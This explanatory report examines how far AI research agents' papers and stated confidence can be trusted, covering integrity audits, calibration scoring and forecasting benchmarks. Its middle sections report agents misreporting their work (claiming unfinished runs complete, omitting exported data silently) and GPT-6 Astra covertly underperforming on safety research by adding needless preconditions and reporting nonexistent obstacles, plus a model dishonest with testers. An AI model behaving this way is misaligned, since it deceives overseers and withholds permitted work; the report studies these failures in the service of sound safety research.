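For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Each follow-up had to be unpublished and worth publishing if done well. The 15 problems come from fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science, and need only a computer. The goal of some is to develop a method that beats an existing one. About half are more exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate.

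Nine research agents attempted every problem. Each had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, as much computing power as the scientist thought necessary, and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the researchers could relaunch it to review and improve its work, for up to five rounds. It had to hand in a paper, the code and the logs, which Lee and colleagues graded on three conditions:

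- **Integrity:** the work is free of fabricated or unverifiable claims.
- **Completeness:** the agent has supplied everything the task required.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the standard that the scientist set in advance.

The agents knew all of these requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was also a contestant, judged each submission four times against a detailed list of questions. A submission passed a question only if at least three of the four judgements were favourable, and it met a condition only if it passed every question.

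No submission met all three conditions. Of the 135, 114 failed on integrity, only one was complete, and none reached the scientist's standard. The last two results are weak evidence of dishonesty. In 128 submissions, files such as a plan time-stamped before the experiments were missing or inadequate, and an agent can truthfully report that its new method did not work well enough. The integrity results bear more directly on whether readers can believe what a paper reports.

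The most common integrity failure, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done. In 23, the agent used data reserved for the final test while developing the method, which can make a method look better than it is. Only two submissions presented results written directly into the code as if the program had computed them. Many submissions failed in several ways. All of these failures can happen without an intention to deceive, and most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in these papers were real results that appeared in the wrong place.

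The agents differed enormously:

| Model | Integrity questions passed | Papers passing all of them (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
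| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 |

A fairly careful agent will often fail under the all-or-nothing rule. A paper that faces 14 questions, with an independent 90% chance of passing each, has only a 23% chance of passing them all. Claude Opus 5.5 did about that well. Under the looser 90% rule, the number of failures falls from 114 to 104. The six weakest agents still fail every time, because they typically got a third or more of the questions wrong.

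### How far to trust the judge

The figure of 114 also depends on an AI judge. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the scientists who wrote the original papers, each of whom read three anonymous AI follow-ups. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' points about whether a follow-up had met its goal. Where its questions covered a major weakness the scientists had named, it agreed about 83% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge can recognise scientific failings, but weaker evidence about integrity, because the scientists were not asked to check the papers against the logs. The comparison also started from the scientists' criticisms, so it could show where the judge missed a flaw, but not where the judge failed acceptable work.

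Automated auditors may raise false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested them on scientific code, and they flagged some code that had passed tests written by scientists. The researchers read 20 of those flags and found that some pointed to real differences between the code and its instructions, while others came from contradictions in the instructions.

AI judges also sometimes give different verdicts on the same submission. In a test on 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 87% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, tested as an alternative judge, did so for 69%. The exact number of failures is therefore uncertain, but using a different judge is unlikely to eliminate the difference between an agent that passes 98% of the questions and one that passes 54%.

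### How the misreporting happens

Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 attempts to see where the agents went wrong. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. It treated a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four versions of a method at two settings each, but its launch program included only one of the settings. The agent then built its completion check from the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. Later reviews repeated the mistake because they relied on the same check.

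In another case, GLM-5.3 wrote in a project file that it had finished all four of its reference runs and compared them with earlier data. The first run was still in progress and later failed.

Some agents caught their own errors. GLM-5.3 first recorded that it had reproduced a theoretical rate at which a strong electric field creates particles. It withdrew the claim when it found that its simulation produced about 39 times as many particles as the theory predicted. But giving agents more time doesn't seem to be enough to make their reports more truthful, since an agent's longer attempts passed no more of the integrity questions than its shorter ones.

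In 34 of the 64 attempts, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. This shows poor persistence, though the reporting can still be honest. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, stated that its method had missed its target and did worse than the existing method on three other materials. Similarly, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex often described the experiments in its papers as pilot or feasibility studies, which reduced fabrication but left the papers with less evidence.

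The same study found much worse reporting by Kimi Code. The rate of mismatches between its papers and its files was 77%, and the rate of fake references, including real works cited with the wrong details, was 72%. Agents may also present accurate numbers selectively. In *OmniScientist* (2026), two-thirds of the rejections by automatic checks concerned the choice of results rather than arithmetic.

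### Experts' ratings of Kosmos

An earlier study asked people, not an AI judge, whether an agent's individual statements were true. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes a research agent from Edison Scientific that analyses a data set and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a paper. The developers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to verify them by doing their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

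They found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate depended on where a statement came from:

| Source of the statement | Share accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Published literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The last figure is based on so few statements that the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports themselves, and describe them as representative. Still, it makes sense that interpretation would be the hardest part, and one of the agent's projects shows why.

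Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled to about 22°C, a state that protects the brain from injury. Its estimates of the 15 largest chemical changes almost exactly matched those of the human team that had collected the data. Both concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out that the brains were making more of these molecules from scratch. But the data recorded only how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it, so a reader could have confirmed every number and still been misled by this conclusion. Mitchener and colleagues accept that it can't be considered definitive.

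A report can be useful even if a fifth of its statements are wrong. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that the findings from one full run would have taken them about six months, so they could spend several weeks checking the findings and still save time. But if each statement has an independent 79.4% chance of being accurate, a reader who relies on ten of them without checking has only about a one in ten chance that all ten are right.

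Kosmos dates from November 2025, and agents have improved since. In *Into the Unknown*, the number of papers with no integrity failure rose from six for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 for GPT-6 Astra, and from zero for Claude Opus 5 to four for Claude Opus 5.5.

### When an agent quietly does worse work

GPT-6 Astra had the best integrity record of the nine agents, but it has also misled researchers at OpenAI, its developer. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI staff using the model for AI safety research noticed in August 2026 that it kept adding unnecessary preconditions, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days, then advanced quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

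To test this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

Open refusals explain little of the gap. When OpenAI excluded them, it narrowed from six percentage points to five. It fell only to 4.7 points when OpenAI excluded attempts in which the model decided in its written reasoning to withhold help, and to 0.75 points when OpenAI excluded every attempt in which that reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

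OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation, though it can't rule out motives that the model didn't write down. A cautious model might reasonably refuse some of the work, such as training other models to evade monitoring. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda's reply that an aligned model would simply tell the user it didn't want to help. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model left part of the requested data out of an export and chose not to mention this in its summary.

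This kind of failure is harder to detect than a wrong number. Suppose an agent makes a half-hearted attempt at a safety technique, records the poor results accurately and concludes that the technique doesn't work. Every figure in the paper would match the logs, so an integrity check like the one in *Into the Unknown* could pass it even though the conclusion is false. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and measuring it required comparing matched tasks.

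The result also makes a model's record on one kind of work weaker evidence about how it will do on another. Someone who had tested GPT-6 Astra only on ordinary coding would have expected it to complete 16% of the safety items too. Testers usually group tasks by subject and difficulty, and few would have separated two technically identical programs because their comments differed. A record is more reliable evidence if it includes tasks that the model might have a reason to avoid.

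Users cannot assume that the next version of a model will be more truthful. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI cancelled the release partly because the model was not honest with testers about which actions it had taken. OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, though they resembled it on most alignment tests.

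### How people compare

People misreport research too, but there is no figure for people that can be fairly compared with these. *Into the Unknown* tested only AI agents, and the Kosmos study did not ask experts to rate human reports in the same way.

The nearest comparison comes from psychology. In *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals* (2011), Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts recalculated statistics in 281 published articles. About 18% of the results were reported incorrectly, and about 15% of the articles contained at least one error that changed whether a finding counted as statistically significant. The errors often favoured the researchers' expectations.

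By contrast, 63% of the papers in *Into the Unknown* contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. This comparison probably favors the psychologists, because Bakker and Wicherts could check only whether the numbers printed in an article were consistent with each other. They would have missed a consistent set of numbers copied from the wrong experiment. The psychology articles had also been through peer review, while the AI papers were first submissions. Many human papers would fail the completeness condition too, since few scientists keep a time-stamped plan and a full log of every run. The weakest agents are very probably less truthful than professional scientists, but it is much less clear whether GPT-6 Astra is.

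### Why systems that prove theorems still misreport experiments

AI systems can settle famous conjectures and yet misstate how many experiments they ran. The main reason is that a proof in Lean has to pass a check that its author doesn't control. If a step is wrong, Lean rejects the proof, and the system can try again until one passes.

No comparable safeguard prevents an agent from writing a false sentence about an experiment. An agent can write "we ran all eight tests" as easily after four tests as after eight. Most agents do run checks, but they often write those checks themselves, and a check can contain the same misunderstanding as the work. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 reported that its paper had passed 21 of 21 checks on files and pages, but none of them tested whether the required description of its methods came before the results.

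Suppose a system makes a mistake in 20% of its attempts at both proofs and experiments. If a perfect checker tested every proof and the system could retry without limit, none of the published proofs would contain a mistake, while 20% of the published experiments would if nothing checked them. The final error rates can therefore differ greatly even when the system is equally careful and capable at both.

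Training may widen the gap. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof with little risk of error, but for open-ended research they often need another model to grade the result, and that grader can reward the wrong thing. IT之家 reports that in certain tests, one of the graders in OpenAI's training scored quietly giving less help higher than either refusing or completing the task. OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the problem.

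Automatic checks could cover more of an experimental paper than they do now. A program can confirm that an agent ran all eight tests, but not that they were a good way to answer the question.

### What this means for the four views

These findings increase the work a person must do to take responsibility for an agent's paper. A scientist who read one of the 135 papers closely and understood its argument would still have missed many of the failures, because they show up only in the code and logs. Whoever signs such a paper needs to inspect those files or have someone else do it.

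Even if proven reliability is enough, few agents have shown it. Six of the nine have records that justify checking everything. GPT-6 Astra's record is more encouraging, with 11 clean papers out of 15, but with so few papers its true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 89%, and it did not repeat its physics record in safety research.

These findings most strongly support the view that each claim must carry checkable evidence, because people found the failures by checking the agents' files. But about a fifth of the statements in the Kosmos reports were wrong, even though every statement cited a source. Someone has to examine the evidence and judge the interpretation separately from the numbers.

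Publishing papers openly helps if the files behind them are published too. Lee and colleagues released their files, which let a second team trace where the unsupported numbers came from. With only the papers, outside checkers would have had 135 plausible manuscripts and little way to tell which to believe.

A better study would give agents and human research teams the same problems and require the same logs from both. Experts who didn't know which papers came from people would check a random sample of claims and grade how serious each error is. *ScientistOne* (2026) proposes measuring the share of numerical claims that trace to a matching entry in the experimental log, which is useful as long as the entry is the right one. The problems should include some that a model might be reluctant to work on, in matched versions like OpenAI's.

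In such a study, the experts would need to check about 700 claims from each side to distinguish reliably between error rates of 10% and 15%, and more if errors cluster in particular papers. If the agents were as accurate as the people, their error rate would no longer justify stricter rules for AI papers, and supporters of such rules would need another reason, such as the lack of anyone to hold responsible.

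## Whether AI systems can state how sure they are

A research agent that gets a fifth of its statements wrong would be much more useful if it marked the doubtful ones, because readers could check those first. This works only if the agent is well calibrated. Researchers can test calibration fairly quickly on short questions, but it is much harder to test on long reports.

### How to measure calibration

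The simplest method is to group claims by stated confidence and count how many in each group are true. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues did this for mathematics in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). On 12 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved shapes, choosing only those it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave an estimate for each one and worked on them until 1 September. The researchers removed 13 that someone had already settled or that were badly stated. The model settled nine of the other 87, with proofs in Lean.

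| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with the average stated chance along the bottom and the share that came true up the side. The points for a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. This model's points all lie far below the diagonal, so it was overconfident at every level.

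Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into a single number. It averages the gaps between stated confidence and the share of true claims, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of claims in group b, N is the total number of claims, p̄_b is the group's average stated confidence, and ȳ_b is the share of the group that is true. For the 87 conjectures, the ECE is 0.513, so the stated chances were on average about 51 percentage points too high. The ECE depends partly on where researchers set the boundaries between groups.

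The Brier score needs no groups. It takes the stated probability p of each claim, subtracts the outcome y (1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false), squares the difference and averages the results:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose an agent makes ten claims at 90% confidence and seven are true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If the agent had stated 70% each time, each true claim would have added 0.09 and each false one 0.49, for a better score of 0.21.

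GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Its estimates were still useful for deciding what to try first. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance of settling, but only five of the other 70. The study may exaggerate the model's usual overconfidence, because a list of problems that a model rates as solvable will tend to include those whose difficulty it most underestimates.

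### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes a claim has probability q but states p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast doesn't affect the last term, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. For the ten claims, q is 0.7, so the last term is 0.21. Stating 90% instead of 70% adds 0.2² = 0.04, which raises the score to 0.25.

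Some sensible-looking rules reward exaggeration instead. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. The average penalty on those ten claims would be 0.42 for stating 70%, but only 0.30 for stating 100%.

A system can be well calibrated without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, because it can always state the base rate, the share of such claims that are true overall. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a system like this as its baseline. The baseline guesses at random on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence, which makes it perfectly calibrated and gives it a Brier score of 0.1875. Similarly, an agent that states 70% for each of ten claims doesn't help a reader find the three false ones. An agent that states 100% for five claims, all true, and 40% for the other five, of which two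 are true, is also perfectly calibrated, but it gets a better Brier score of 0.12 and its readers know which five claims to check.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) points out that a good Brier score doesn't prove good calibration. If a system states 99% confidence in each of 50 claims and 47 are true, its Brier score is an excellent 0.059, yet it is wrong six times as often as its stated confidence implies. That could be disastrous for someone who needs to be 99% sure before acting. Developers should therefore publish the reliability diagram as well as the score.

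### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess like this partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure.

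Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They don't think adding a few special tests of honesty would help much while developers still compete on the others. They propose changing how the main tests are scored. The model would be instructed to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

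At a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say "I don't know". At 90% it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, both choices have an expected score of 0.

The threshold can reflect the stakes. For example, a threshold of 75%, which carries a penalty of three points, suits a decision in which an error does three times as much harm as a success does good. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to work out the actual harm for every use, and say that even an arbitrary threshold would be fair if the instructions stated it.

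Testers could also run the same questions at several confidence thresholds. As the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, a well-calibrated model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of its answers right. This tests whether the model acts on its uncertainty, even if it never states a number.

Developers can also reward good calibration during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding only right answers often worsens calibration. They had models state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward, which improved both accuracy and calibration. Under this scheme, confident errors receive less reward than hesitant ones, and right answers still receive the most.

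Both methods work best when each question has one short answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a longer response could count as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though they accept that counting its errors would be more natural. Under the strict rule, nearly every 40-page report would fail, so testers would need to score reports claim by claim.

### Measurements on factual questions and proofs

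Tests from 2026 show that some models are fairly well calibrated and others are badly overconfident. In July, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models, each of which answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times. Some questions were nearly impossible to answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day, so a well-calibrated model should have indicated that it was guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, but one person is a weak benchmark. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, came last with 0.367.

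A September audit of AI agents that answer questions, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for almost every answer. In one condition, it gave 123 such answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. That level of confidence implies about two errors, and there were 21. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely, which gives readers at least some chance of telling which of its answers are more likely to be right.

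Models may be better at judging finished work than at predicting whether they can do it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that involved filling gaps in proofs. These are far below the 0.513 for the open conjectures, but the models and the difficulty of the tasks also differed.

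### AI forecasters against the best people

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison between AI systems and people, because both can answer the same questions and be scored against what happens. In late 2025, the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.102, still 0.017 worse than that of superforecasters, the best human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026.

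In July 2026, sooner than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them came from the company Cassi AI.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasters had worked largely alone, although teams do better. Their forecasts also dated from 2024, so the comparison with current systems rests on a statistical adjustment, which the institute agrees becomes less reliable over time.

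Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) found that all the models it tested moved close to the market's forecast when they could see the price, and none reliably beat it. The blogger Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the prices they were given. Those forecasters include the superforecasters, so the result doesn't show that people were better than AI systems.

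Other tests avoid some of these problems. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly puts the same live questions to a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems. In the table, a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Round | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
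| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the last difference could easily be due to chance. That doesn't prove the teams are equally good, and people still took the top four places in the individual rankings. In a separate open contest, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

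Wang, Wang and Deng hid market prices from the AI systems. They gave eight models 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before that date. They scored the forecasts on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where always stating 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The five best models scored 57 or 58. On the 54 questions that also had a market price, the best three scored slightly above the market, so copying market prices can't explain their results. Yet on about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a forecaster who always stated 50%.

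Together, these results suggest that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on short-range questions. Their stated probabilities may still need correcting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, found that a simple correction improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The method, called Platt scaling, uses past results to choose two numbers, a and b, and then adjusts each new forecast:

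log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a forecast of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). Users with a record of similar questions can therefore make an overconfident system's forecasts more accurate without retraining it.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

A report can also mislead by making a stronger claim than its evidence supports. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) treats matching a claim's strength to its evidence as another kind of calibration. In Li's framework, evidence licenses a claim when it provides enough support for a claim of that strength. A licensed claim isn't necessarily true, since later evidence can overturn it, and a true claim may not yet have enough evidence to be licensed.

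One of Li's examples is Co-Scientist, a Google system that suggested existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Researchers then tested some of its suggestions on cells in a laboratory. Someone could describe the result at three strengths:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system proposed this drug as a possible treatment for the disease. | The idea is plausible and consistent with published research. |
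| The drug was active against leukaemia cells of these types in the laboratory. | A controlled experiment with suitable statistics and checks on the test itself. |
| The drug can treat people with the disease. | Evidence that it is safe and effective in patients, confirmed by outside researchers. |

The laboratory tests support the second claim but not the third. A calibrated report would make the strongest claim the evidence supports and identify the stronger claim it does not support. It would also be a mistake to understate the result by writing only that "the system proposed a drug", which leaves out the successful experiment.

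Authors can match a claim to its evidence by using a weaker verb, limiting the claim to certain conditions, or describing an association instead of a cause. Li would also judge the impression that a title or figure gives. A paper might describe the cell experiment accurately throughout and still mislead people with the title "AI discovers leukaemia treatment".

Even a real experiment may not support the claims reported about it. Reports that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had discovered 43 new materials needed correcting after publication. The laboratory had made target compounds, but showing that they were new required identifying each one correctly and comparing it with existing databases.

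An AI system's summary can be poorly calibrated even when its probabilities are well calibrated. For example, an agent might be right to put 95% on a laboratory result about a drug and 5% on the drug ever helping patients, but then write a summary that mentions only patients.

Li's framework is conceptual, and Li has not tested whether experts would agree on which claims a body of evidence justifies. The scale behind it, which runs from a proposed idea to a practical application, also doesn't fit every case. It ranks evidence that a drug works in patients above evidence of how the drug works, but a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. A journal could still use the framework by asking reviewers what evidence each main claim would require and whether the paper provides it.

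### What a long report would have to state

Suppose a ministry asks a research agent whether a carbon tax would reduce manufacturing employment, and the agent returns a report with 200 claims. Some are about past employment, some are forecasts, and some are about what would have happened under a different policy. A single confidence figure for the whole report would be almost impossible to check.

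An AI system should give a probability for each claim that its conclusion depends on, and say what would make the claim true and by when. For example, it could replace "Manufacturing will suffer", which is too vague to score, with "Manufacturing employment will be at least 2% lower in December 2029 than in December 2026". If the system writes "likely" instead of a number, the word needs a fixed meaning, as in some intelligence reports.

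Checking all 200 claims might take months, but a random sample can reveal serious overconfidence. If the agent states 90% for every claim and an economist checks 40, about 36 should be true. If only 30 are, the agent is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated one would do that badly only about once in 200 samples, assuming the errors are independent. The economist should choose the sample after the agent has finished, so the agent can't take extra care over those claims.

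Even before the outcome is known, readers can also check whether a report's probabilities are consistent with one another. If a conclusion requires five claims to be true and each is 90% likely, the conclusion can be at most 90% likely, or 59% if the claims are independent. A report that gives such a conclusion a 95% chance must be wrong about at least one of its probabilities.

Some claims can never be clearly settled, such as how many jobs a country would have kept if its government had introduced a tax more slowly. An agent can still give a probability to show readers what its analysis implies, but that probability shouldn't count towards its calibration record. For these claims, the norm should focus on the wording and the evidence, and the agent should name any consequences that people could check. For example, if a slower introduction would have saved jobs by giving factories time to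 replace equipment, factories that had already replaced theirs should have lost fewer jobs.

### Whether calibration on short questions carries over

A good record on short questions is weak evidence about long reports, because calibration can vary greatly between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 16 percentage points on the questions in the September audit, while GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident by 51 points about the open conjectures. A reader who subtracted 16 points from Sol Ultra's stated confidence, based on the audit, would still have expected far too many proofs.

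Forecasting skill doesn't always transfer from one kind of question to another either. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. AI systems have improved since, and the institute is preparing a new test.

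Events further in the future are also harder to forecast. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) gave 30 models 4,655 yes-or-no questions about a simulated world, where researchers can see the outcome without waiting years. The models did worse on questions about the more distant future. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be less accurate about distant events, so this doesn't show that the models were badly calibrated. But such a forecaster would also become less confident, so the useful test is whether a model's stated confidence falls as fast as its accuracy.

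Researchers could test whether calibration carries over from short questions to real reports. They would have one agent answer several hundred short questions and write many long reports, each with a main conclusion that events will settle within a year. They would use the short questions to work out a correction to the agent's stated confidence, then apply it to the conclusions. If the correction improved the conclusions' Brier score about as much as it improved the score on new short questions, calibration would have carried over, at least for reports of that kind.

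If an agent stated 90% confidence in its conclusions but only 80% of them were true, the study would need about 85 independent conclusions for a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Those conclusions would have to come from many reports, because claims in the same report often depend on the same assumptions and turn out wrong together.

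## How much weight a reader should give an AI system's conclusion

A reader usually knows something about a subject before seeing an AI system's conclusion about it. Bayes' theorem, a rule from probability theory, gives the ideal way to combine that knowledge with the conclusion. Few readers will do the arithmetic, but the theorem also shows which facts about a system matter and where people's instincts are wrong.

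### The ideal rule

The theorem is simplest in terms of odds. A hypothesis with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. When a system endorses the hypothesis, the reader should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the system endorses true hypotheses with how often it endorses false ones:

new odds = old odds × P(endorses | true) / P(endorses | false)

Suppose a research agent endorses 90% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the hypothesis had a 10% probability of being true, the endorsement raises that to 33%, so it is still twice as likely to be false as true. Of 1,000 such hypotheses, 100 are true and the agent endorses 90 of them, but it also endorses 180 of the 900 false ones.

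The same endorsement would raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 82%. An agent's reliability therefore depends on both how good it is and what people ask it about. A developer who tested this agent on questions where half the hypotheses were true could honestly report a reliability of 82%. A reader who then used it on unlikely hypotheses would find that two in three of its endorsements were wrong.

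### When a second opinion counts

If another system has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, its endorsement multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, raising them to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. But a copy that shares all of the original's errors will endorse the same 270 hypotheses, so the probability will stay at 33%.

Most cases fall in between. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how novices can choose between rival experts, worked out what a second opinion adds once the reader has heard the first:

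P(second agrees | first endorses, true) / P(second agrees | first endorses, false)

A guru's blind followers agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the agreement of even a thousand of them is no evidence that the guru is right. The same is true of someone who agrees only 40% of the time, if they are just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. A second opinion helps if its source might have caught a mistake, for instance by running a separate experiment or by looking hard for objections before agreeing.

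In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. Followers who compared several gurus before picking one seem to provide some evidence. But copies of a model make no such choice, and researchers can measure how often different models get the same questions wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. This implies that when one model is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. So when two of them agree, the chance that they are right rises only from 92% to 95%, instead of to 99% as it would with independent errors.

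Even when several AI systems all agree, they can be wrong more often than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models' votes were equivalent to about two independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%.

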